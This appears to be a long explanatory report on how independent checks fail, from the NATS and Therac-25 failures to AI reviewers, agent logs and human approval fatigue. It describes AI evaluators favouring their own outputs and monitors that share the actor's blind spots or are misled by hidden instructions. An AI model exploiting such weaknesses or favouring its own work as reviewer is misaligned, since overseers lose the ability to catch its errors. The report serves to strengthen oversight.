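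1. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added extra waypoints to the plan and sent it to the UK.
2. The NATS software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and began to look for the point where it would leave.
3. It rejected two possible exit points because they were not in the airline's original plan.
4. It then considered Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, so the software accepted it.
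5. In the original plan, however, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered.
6. The software recognised that this was impossible and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers.

The backup took over immediately, received the same plan, followed the same logic and disconnected too. Both systems were down about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

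The main and backup systems had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in different rooms, but they ran the same software on identical hardware. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, said that the backup was mainly for failures of hardware or of connections to other systems. Its separation from the main system protected it well against a power cut but not at all against a flight plan that the software could not handle. The dependence between two safeguards can therefore vary greatly with the kind of fault, and a single figure for the pair can hide this.

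Restarting the system did not help either. The plan stayed at the front of a queue, so each time engineers reconnected the software, it received the plan again and stopped. A retry with the same input and the same logic is not a new check, however long people wait before making it. The manufacturer's engineers recognised the problem more than four hours after the failure and told NATS to isolate the message. Automatic processing resumed after almost six hours.

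Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but they could process only about 60 an hour instead of about 800. NATS kept flying safe by restricting traffic, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

Both computers had failed by rejecting a valid plan, not by letting an error through. NATS defended the decision to stop. The software could not tell whether one plan or many were faulty, and stopping raised an alarm so that an engineer could investigate. The Civil Aviation Authority's review panel still thought the design should have set the troublesome plan aside. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have kept from the backup any data that had already stopped the main system.

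NATS had specified that the software should handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the programmers missed part of the necessary logic, and later testing did not reveal the omission. The software had processed over 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination of conditions. That record is good evidence that the software rarely fails, but it is almost no evidence of whether the backup will work when the main system fails.

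Running different software on the backup might have prevented the shutdown. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communications with aircraft. It said the main obstacle to doing the same for flight plans was the cost of developing, integrating and assuring a second version. Neither company knew of another air traffic provider that used different backup software for flight plans.

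### An AI reviewer and an AI actor

A company that uses one AI model to write code and another to review it also has to consider whether both could fail in the same way. Two copies of a model resemble the two NATS computers, although a model's answers can vary between runs. Even models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public code.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adapts a formula that Eckhardt and Lee developed for redundant software. For each task, let *b* be the chance that the actor makes an error and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses the error if there is one. Across all tasks, the proportion that end in an undetected error is

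*P*(escape) = mean(*b*) × mean(*t*) + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The covariance, Cov(*b*, *t*), is positive when the reviewer tends to do badly on the same tasks as the actor. The formula assumes that the actor's and reviewer's failures are independent on any given task.

Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard. The actor makes an error in 1% of the easy tasks and 21% of the hard ones, which is 3% overall. The reviewer misses 10% of errors in easy tasks and 60% in hard ones, which averages 15% across all tasks. Multiplying the two averages gives 4.5 undetected errors per 1,000 tasks. The true figure is 13.5, three times as many, because the actor makes most of its errors on the hard tasks, where the reviewer misses a larger share of them.

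Checks can fail together even without shared training, because some problems are difficult for everyone. John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a common origin makes the problem worse for AI models. If training has led a model to write a flawed pattern, the pattern looks normal to that model and probably also to a reviewer with similar training.

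Several measurements summarised in the preprint point in this direction:

- Two preprints from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found that the agents' programs often shared failures.
- Goel and colleagues measured how often models agree on their mistakes, after adjusting for agreement by chance. They found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and argued that this undermines the use of models to oversee other models.
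- Panickssery and colleagues found that models acting as evaluators recognise their own outputs and favour them.
- An analysis of about 331,000 C programs from nine models found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of them. The models differed only slightly and made broadly the same coding errors.

Self-preference is a particular concern when the same model acts and reviews, because it may bias the model's judgment even on tasks the model could otherwise assess well. The C programs show that different models write similar flaws, but this is less direct evidence, because a model might still recognise a flaw when asked to look for one. The preprint presents the larger claim, that AI builders, defenders and testers from a common origin all fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

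Using different models probably helps, but choosing another vendor gives little assurance that their errors will be independent. The nine models that wrote the C programs shared most of their weaknesses, and Goel and colleagues' result suggests that this overlap may grow as models improve. Models from different vendors can also receive the same instructions and retrieve the same documents, so a malicious instruction hidden in one document could mislead both.

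A different method of checking can provide more independence than a different model. A program that tests code against fixed rules does not rely on the patterns a language model has learned as normal, and it can reliably find the kinds of error its rules cover. In principle, two deliberately different methods can catch more errors than two that fail independently, if each is strongest where the other is weakest. But if the specification is wrong, code that follows it can pass every check based on it.

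A company can measure how dependent its reviewer is on the actor by comparing two miss rates. It plants known errors that did not come from the actor and records the share the reviewer misses, then records the share of the actor's own errors the reviewer misses. Equal rates, a ratio of 1, would indicate independence. In the example above, the reviewer would miss 45% of the actor's errors and 15% of planted errors spread evenly across the tasks, a ratio of 3.

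In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities without human help. This shows that AI reviewers can catch many errors, and a company would give up a valuable check by refusing to use them. But the result does not show how many vulnerabilities the same systems would find in code they had written themselves.

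A reviewer's independence also depends on the order in which it sees the evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. An AI reviewer that starts with the actor's explanation of its code could be misled in a similar way, even if the two models have nothing else in common.

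## What is lost when the system that acts also writes the record

In many automated systems, the same software decides, acts and then writes the record that people later use to find out what it did. If the software was wrong about the situation when it acted, the record will often contain the same mistake. A reviewer who starts with an AI model's explanation of its own code is relying on this kind of record.

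### Three uses of a record

People can use the record of a drug dose in three ways:

- As a condition for acting: the pump cannot start until the order and the reasons for it are in storage, where a pharmacist or another program can examine them.
- As a signal for intervening: a nurse watches the flow rate on the display and stops the pump if it looks wrong.
- As evidence afterwards: a physician or investigator reads the chart to find out what the patient received.

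When software writes an entry while giving a dose, the entry cannot be required before the dose begins. If the dose takes only a second, no one can read the entry in time to intervene. The entry can then serve only as evidence, provided it is accurate.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a security vendor's preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, separates control over an action from control over the official account of it. The account can still affect events when a system uses it as an input to a later action. If a chart wrongly shows that a patient missed the morning dose, for example, someone may give it again. Something similar happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

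### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, built by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is known to have given massive radiation overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government files. In *Medical Devices*, a later version of the account, Leveson notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

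The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current, because the beam had to strike a target and pass through a filter that absorbed much of it. For electron treatment, magnets spread the weaker beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient at nearly full strength.

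The software controlled nearly every step:

1. It set the beam and the turntable according to the operator's entries.
2. It compared the settings with the prescription and displayed "verified" if they matched.
3. It displayed "beam ready" and turned on the beam at the operator's command.
4. It displayed the dose, using readings from radiation detectors on the turntable.

The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks. An interlock is a device or rule that prevents an action until a stated condition holds. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

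AECL had also weakened the "verified" check before it installed the first machine. Operators set some values in the treatment room and then typed the same values at the console so that the software could compare the two. When operators complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the values by pressing the return key, which meant that the software compared any value they copied this way with itself.

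### How the display led to more radiation

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. The software was already setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it could miss a correction made within that time. One part of the program then positioned the turntable for electrons, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The software apparently did not compare the two. The screen showed the corrected entry, followed by "verified" and "beam ready".

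When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. In fact, the dose was so high that it had saturated the detectors, which then gave a low reading. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died from complications of the overdose five months later.

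The display was similarly wrong in at least two other accidents. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad is an older unit of radiation dose).

| Accident | Dose on the display | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | "No dose", after each of five attempts | 13,000 to 17,000 rads |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 6 units of the 202 requested | 16,500 to 25,000 rads |
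| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 7 rads, all from two earlier test exposures | 8,000 to 10,000 rads |

The operators continued treatment because the display showed a missing dose or an underdose, and their training had not prepared them to doubt it. The Tyler operator testified that she had learned in training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

The Yakima accident had a different software fault. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was above zero. The counter went up by one each time a setup routine ran, but it could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero, so the software skipped the check. The console displayed "beam ready", and the beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for aligning the patient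 with a light.

### What investigators could and could not find out

After the first known overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The clinic had no paper copy of the treatment data because the printout feature was off. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty position switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. The company modified the switch system and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. Partly because of that claim, staff in Yakima did not suspect the machine when a patient developed a striped burn in December 1985.

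Leveson and Turner argue that without a record of the machine's internal state, investigators cannot tell whether a sensor gave wrong information, the software sent a wrong command, or the equipment carried out a correct one badly. They think the Hamilton overdose was probably caused by a software error.

Sources outside the software eventually helped explain the accidents. After a second overdose in Tyler, which killed another patient, the hospital physicist Fritz Hager worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager first measured about 804 rads, then realised that the detector was saturated. With a wider measuring range he found more than 4,000 rads, and AECL later measured 25,000 at the centre of the beam.

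In Yakima in 1987, the operator forgot to remove a sheet of film from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed another film with the turntable in the wrong position, and the two appeared to match. The first film was useful because the beam had marked it without any software in between.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited the settings in unusual ways blew the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week. The Therac-20's independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. The blown fuses were also a kind of record, but nobody connected them with the software until a physicist there heard about the Tyler accidents.

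AECL's final plan of 1987 added a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse, an interlock tied to the equipment for X-ray treatment, and a sensor that let operators see the turntable's position for themselves. An independent consultant had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses. Users also asked for a printed audit trail, but AECL replied that the computer had too little memory.

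Better records alone would probably not have prevented the later accidents. AECL had no proper procedure for following up reports. Months after the company had investigated the Hamilton accident, its staff told the Tyler physicist that they knew of no earlier overdoses. Leveson and Turner blame a combination of organisational and technical causes. Hardware interlocks are not a complete solution either. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Such a backup can share the errors it is supposed to catch.

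### Horizon and the cash in the till

In the Therac-25 accidents, people trusted the machine's record over a patient's report of pain. The UK Post Office trusted its accounting system, Horizon, over the subpostmasters who ran its branches. When Horizon showed shortfalls in their accounts, the Post Office treated these as missing money. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, errors in Horizon caused the unexplained shortfalls that led to hundreds of wrongful convictions.

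The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that courts convicted about 1,000 people in the period that a public inquiry examined, and that some senior people at the Post Office knew the original Horizon system was capable of error. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, speaks of "misplaced reliance" on Horizon in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*. By early 2026, a special Act of Parliament had led to 611 convictions being quashed, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

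A second source is of little use unless people are willing to believe it. A subpostmaster who counted the cash had a figure that did not come from Horizon. If the count differed from Horizon's figure, that showed only that one of them was wrong or that money was missing. Treating Horizon's figure as the true one turned the only independent check into evidence against the person who had made it.

### Recording the intention before the action

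It is safer if the system must store a record of the intended action and its grounds before it can act, and a separate instrument then observes the outcome. For a drug dose, the grounds would include the weight, allergies and test results that the software used.

Suppose a hospital's dosing system cannot start the pump until it has stored such a record on a separate computer, and a flow sensor that the software does not control then measures the dose. The table compares this arrangement with a single entry that the system writes when it finishes.

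| When the system fails | With a pre-action record and a separate reading | With one entry at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before it stores the intention | No record, so the system did not give the dose | No entry; the patient may or may not have received the dose |
| After it stores the intention but before it acts | The planned dose and its grounds, but not whether the patient received it | No entry; the same uncertainty, with no sign that the system planned a dose |
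| After it acts but before the reading is in storage | The same as in the previous row | No entry; the same uncertainty, though the patient has received the dose |
| After the reading is in storage | The planned dose and the measured dose, which the investigator can compare | The system's own account, if it finished writing it |

An investigator who finds a recorded intention with no outcome cannot tell from the records whether the patient received the dose, but knows that a dose may have been given, to which patient, and how much drug to look for in the pump or the patient's blood. If the system writes only one entry, at the end, nobody may realise that anything happened. If the sensor has its own power and storage, it can also keep recording when the dosing software crashes, which would show whether the patient received the dose.

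The content of the record matters as much as its timing. In Tyler, a record of the operator's final entries would have shown a normal electron treatment. To reveal the fault, the record would have needed to include the commands sent to the turntable and the beam, which contradicted each other. The separate instrument also has to work in the conditions an accident creates. The Therac-25's detectors were separate equipment, but they could not measure an extreme overdose.

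A record written before the system acts gives an examiner an account of the grounds for the action that the system cannot revise to fit what happened, but it is not a checkpoint by itself.

### Write-ahead logging

Databases have used this order for decades, in a technique called write-ahead logging. Suppose a bank's database has to move £100 from account A to account B:

1. The database writes to a log that A will change from £500 to £400 and B from £200 to £300.
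2. It adds an entry, called a commit, which marks the transfer as final, and makes sure that the log is in permanent storage before it confirms the transfer.
3. It changes the stored balances, either before or after the commit, but never before the log entry for that change is in permanent storage.

If the power fails after the database has changed A but not B, £100 appears to have vanished. On restart, the database reads the log. If it finds the commit, it completes the transfer by changing B. If it doesn't, it restores A to £500. Without the log, the database would have no record that the two balances belonged to one unfinished transfer.

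The technique works so well partly because a database can safely repeat or undo its own changes. If it has already set A to £400, setting it to £400 again does no harm. A system that acts on the outside world usually cannot repeat or undo its actions so safely. If a dosing system crashes and its record shows an intended dose but no outcome, repeating the action could give the patient a double dose. The system should therefore check whether the first dose was given before it tries again. The Therac-25 operators could resume a treatment with a single key, up to five times, without any such check.

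Write-ahead logging protects a database from interruptions but not from wrong instructions. If someone enters the wrong account number, the database will log the mistaken transfer and restore it after a crash.

Recording first also has a drawback, because the system has to wait for the storage before it acts. The wait is usually short, but if the storage fails, the system cannot act at all. That is acceptable for a routine dose but not during a resuscitation, so a hospital would need a way to give urgent drugs by hand and record them afterwards.

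### What the rules ask for

US drug regulation covers several of these uses. Section 11.10 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out controls for electronic records, including a system check that enforces the "permitted sequencing of steps and events, as appropriate". In a drug factory, this could mean that the software will not start mixing until it has a record of the weighing. The record is then a condition for acting, although "as appropriate" leaves the company to decide where it needs such checks.

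The same section requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when operators create, change or delete electronic records. Changes must not hide earlier entries, which makes it hard for an employee to rewrite a bad test result. But the trail is independent of the operator, not the software, and it mainly shows what happened to the records. If the software stores a false measurement and nobody edits it, the audit trail will show nothing wrong.

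US good manufacturing practice rules, which govern quality in making medicines, require manufacturers to document production steps when they perform them, and European guidance is similar. This requirement makes sense for people, who forget details or may be tempted to fill in a form at the end of a shift. It adds much less when the software that performs a step also records it, because an entry made a millisecond after the action can contain the same error as the action.

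Another US rule normally requires manufacturers to have one person do certain steps, such as weighing ingredients, and a second person check them. If automated equipment does a step, one person must still check that the equipment did it properly.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not yet apply, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must at least record the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

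These logs could help someone notice a problem and intervene, but Article 12 does not require the system to store a record before it acts, or a separate instrument to observe the outcome. A provider could apparently comply by having the AI system log its own account of what happened, although other parts of the Act may require more.

### Signed records for AI agents

AI agents, which use tools to edit files, send messages or make payments, have prompted new proposals for records that outsiders can check. _The evidence.* Family_ (Msebenzi, 2026) is one such proposal, an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is a work in progress, not an agreed standard, and expires in January 2027.

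Under this proposal, the agent's operator signs a record of each action with a secret key. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, a short code calculated from that previous record's content. If someone later alters a record, neither its signature nor the hash in the next record will match it. Anyone with the records and the operator's public key can check this without trusting the operator's computers. The check returns "valid", "invalid" or, if it cannot be completed, "unverifiable".

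"Valid" means that the record has not changed since the operator signed it. It doesn't mean that the record was true at that moment. If the Therac-25 had signed its display readings, the entry of 6 units delivered would have passed every test. Msebenzi acknowledges this limit and several others:

- An operator who controls every copy can write two consistent histories of the same session and show each to a different person.
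- The times in the records come from the operator's own clock, so they do not prove when an action occurred.
- The signatures do not establish which AI model produced the action, or whether the result was correct or safe.

The weak timestamps are a problem for pre-action records too. A signed note dated one second before a payment could have been written after it. To show that the note came first, the operator could deposit it with an outside party and require that party's receipt before the payment goes through.

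The draft covers only records made after the action, and it states that they do not permit or block anything. It relies on two companion proposals for checks beforehand. Each record has a field meant to link it to the earlier authorisation, so that a verifier could confirm that the agent did what someone had approved. In the existing software, however, this field contains only a hash of the record itself, so the most valuable link is still missing, as the draft acknowledges.

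The draft still has two other useful features. Operators must record actions that a rule or person blocked, which lets a reader see whether the checks ever block anything. They must also respond when recording fails, either by letting the agent continue and reporting the failure, or by withholding the result so that the agent does not build on an unrecorded action. Withholding the result makes the record a condition for the next step, but not for the action itself.

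Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. Of these documents, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only six clearly showed where in the process someone could stop an action, and only four clearly showed whether the check on the result was independent of the agent. The sample is not representative because the researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have controls they do not describe publicly. The gap still suggests that developers explain logging much more readily than how anyone could refuse an action or check it independently.

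Shi and DiFranzo worry that detailed logs can become a substitute for accountability, because users have to find the errors after it is too late to intervene.

For many agents, another party already keeps a separate record of the outcome. A bank records payments, for example, and an airline records bookings. Comparing these records with the agent's log would catch a payment that the agent reported but never made, or one that it made twice, but not a payment to the wrong supplier if the two records agree. Catching that error requires knowing what the user asked for, and the most reliable source is the user's original request, stored where the agent cannot change it.

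## How human approval weakens in routine use

After AECL let Therac-25 operators copy treatment values with the return key, the procedure still included a verification step, but that step no longer compared anything. Human approval can weaken in the same way without any change to the software. The reviewer can still refuse requests and still clicks a button for each one, but no longer examines what they are approving.

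### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

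Monitoring an automated process and taking over when it fails both get harder as the automation improves. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, yet they usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal work. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance suggesting that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

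Another of her ironies is that when a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information faster than a person, a person cannot check in real time that the decision is correct. The approver can judge only whether the decision seems acceptable, and so will probably approve a wrong action that looks normal.

People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid monitored better.

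Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that AI agents make these problems worse. Users trying to finish a task must also judge every action the agent proposes, often many times an hour. They develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are right. The concern is plausible, but nobody has yet measured such a loop.

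Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions that are still in progress.

### Drift toward the limit of safety

Bainbridge explains why an individual's attention fails, but organisations also let it happen, for reasons the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries: the point where the organisation goes bankrupt, the point where staff have more work than they can bear, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push for more output at lower cost, and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work toward the safety limit, and people may not know where that limit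 is until they cross it.

Layers of protection can hide this drift. If a nurse skips a check on an order that the pharmacist has already corrected, nothing bad happens, and the nurse concludes that the shortcut is harmless. The pharmacist may be concluding the same thing about the nurse's check. Each shortcut is safe only while the other person still checks. Rasmussen therefore expected layered defences to degenerate over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

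Reviewers who approve requests can drift in the same way. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each request in the first month and finds nothing wrong. Cutting each review to one minute, and later to 20 seconds, saves time and does no visible harm. The reviewer gets no feedback until a bad request goes through and someone notices the damage.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to regard a breach of safety norms as normal because it has repeatedly done no harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells her main example, the space shuttle Challenger. For years, engineers had documented erosion of the seals in its booster rockets, but NASA took each safe return as support for flying again. By the night before the fatal launch in 1986, engineers who wanted to wait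 had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

Barkett and colleagues believe that AI companies are drifting in the same way as they face pressure to release products and largely write and enforce their own safety rules. They base the pattern on three disasters, and acknowledge that these can show how drift operates but not how often it ends in failure. Rasmussen's account is similarly limited, because it predicts the direction of drift but not its speed. Measuring drift at a particular checkpoint requires repeatedly testing what its reviewers catch.

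### Going solid

Drift usually takes months or years, but a checkpoint can also weaken within an hour. Richard Cook, a physician, and Jens Rasmussen described how this happens in *"Going Solid"* (2005). The title is a term from nuclear power. In many reactors, the vessel that regulates pressure normally has a cushion of steam above the water, which absorbs small changes. If the vessel fills completely with water, it has "gone solid", and a slight change in temperature or volume can cause a large change in pressure. The crew at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling water partly because they feared the vessel would go solid.

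A hospital's slack consists of empty beds and staff with time to spare. If intensive care has a free bed, surgeons can operate as planned even when another patient recovers slowly. When every bed is full, the operation has to wait until a patient leaves intensive care for the ward. That patient needs a ward bed, which may be occupied by someone waiting for a relative to drive them home, so a traffic jam can delay surgery. The hospital has the same staff and procedures as the day before, but it has gone from loosely coupled to tightly coupled.

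Cook and Rasmussen attributed the loss of this slack partly to better management and information systems, which allow hospitals to run closer to full capacity. They presented a model with illustrations and did not measure how many accidents result.

Reviewers need slack too. A reviewer with time to spare can hold a doubtful request, check a second source or ask a colleague. Without that time, every extra minute spent on one request delays all the others, so the reviewer has a reason to approve whatever looks normal.

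### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company runs 50 AI agents, and each sends 12 requests for approval an hour. A single reviewer would have 6 seconds for each of the 600 requests. If a proper review takes two minutes, even a skilled reviewer would have too little time for each request, and the company would need 20 reviewers working without pause to review them all properly.

Even 20 reviewers are too few, because requests do not arrive evenly. During a quiet minute some reviewers have nothing to do, and they can't save that minute for the next burst. If they need every minute to keep up, they never recover the lost time, and the queue keeps growing. For one reviewer, a standard model with random arrivals and varying review times gives the average wait as

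*W* = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *s* is the average review time and *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. As *ρ* approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait rises very steeply. The table applies the same assumptions to a team that shares the 600 requests, and compares it with one person who handles fewer requests but is just as busy.

| Reviewers in the team | Share of time busy | Average wait with the team | Average wait with one equally busy reviewer |
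|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 22 | 91% | 34 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 21 | 95% | 1.5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A large team copes much better because someone is usually free. But cutting it from 25 people to 21 still makes the average wait about 18 times as long and leaves almost no room for a surge. Even the team of 25 can review only 750 requests an hour. If the agents send 1,200 in one hour, 450 will be waiting by the end, and a new request will wait 36 minutes. By then, the situation the agent described may have changed, so the approval could be out of date. Once demand returns to normal, the team needs another three hours to clear the backlog.

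In the model, reviewers always spend two minutes on each request. Real reviewers are likely to speed up when the queue grows, which keeps it short but makes their reviews superficial. A manager who watches only the length of the queue will then think an overloaded team is coping.

Interacting agents can overload oversight faster than people can intervene, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). A company can avoid this by hiring more reviewers, slowing the agents down or sending fewer requests to people.

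### The San Francisco power cut

The queueing model also assumes that requests arrive independently. But a single event can cause many machines to send requests at once, as happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, described the event in *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The surge in requests caused a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

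Remote staff who can easily handle requests on a normal day may be overwhelmed when one cause affects the whole fleet. A company that plans staffing from average demand would not discover this beforehand. Waiting was probably the safer default for a car unsure about a junction, but it meant the car blocked the road when staff were slow to answer.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and they had worked in smaller outages. It responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which should reduce requests. This suggests that Waymo considered many of the confirmations unnecessary. The account comes from the company and omits how many requests the staff received and how long the cars waited.

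### How often people approve what AI agents ask

The best data on routine approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it originally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Discussions of approval fatigue often quote this number, but the post doesn't describe the sample or method behind it.

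A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97%. That rate alone does not show that users are careless, because if 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. The post also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do refuse requests that are less frequent and more meaningful. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and the comparison doesn't show how many dangerous commands they miss.

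Anthropic tested whether people reviewing permission requests would catch a dangerous one. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

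The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also reach 50 requests sooner. The testers had no real files to lose, so developers working on their own projects might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing manual approval. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

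The replacement, called auto mode, uses a second AI model to classify each risky action as allowed or blocked. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the two tended to miss the same commands.

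Many users had already stopped approving every action by hand. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests, and almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

An earlier Anthropic study found that users approve fewer actions manually as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This could be sensible, but it depends on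 the sustained attention that Bainbridge thought people could not provide.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reproduced in The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the trend away from manual approval may simply reflect some users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product.

### How much review a reliability target requires

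A company that reviews only some of an agent's work has to decide how much to review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 16 AI systems and 750 medical audit cases. In one type of case, the systems had to judge whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. The researchers accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and counted the rest as going to a human reviewer. They chose the threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

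The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*,

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are correct, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct.

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76% with statistical confidence, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of the cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong.

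*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) repeats these two review shares but does not mention that Chatrath and colleagues had no human review the cases and instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.

If reviewers instead approved every verdict, accuracy would be around 73%, the same as for the AI system alone. The company could still report that people had reviewed 30% of the cases with Sonnet 5, or 39% with GPT-5.4. A rough calculation from the study's statistical lower bounds suggests that, to meet the target, reviewers would have to get about 68% of their cases right with Sonnet 5 and about 81% with GPT-5.4. The system was least confident about these cases, so they may be harder than average for people too.

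The 76% target is modest for medical work. At a target of 85%, every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases, even with reviewers who were assumed to be wrong in only one case out of ten. Because of that assumed error rate, no arrangement in the study could exceed 90% reliability.

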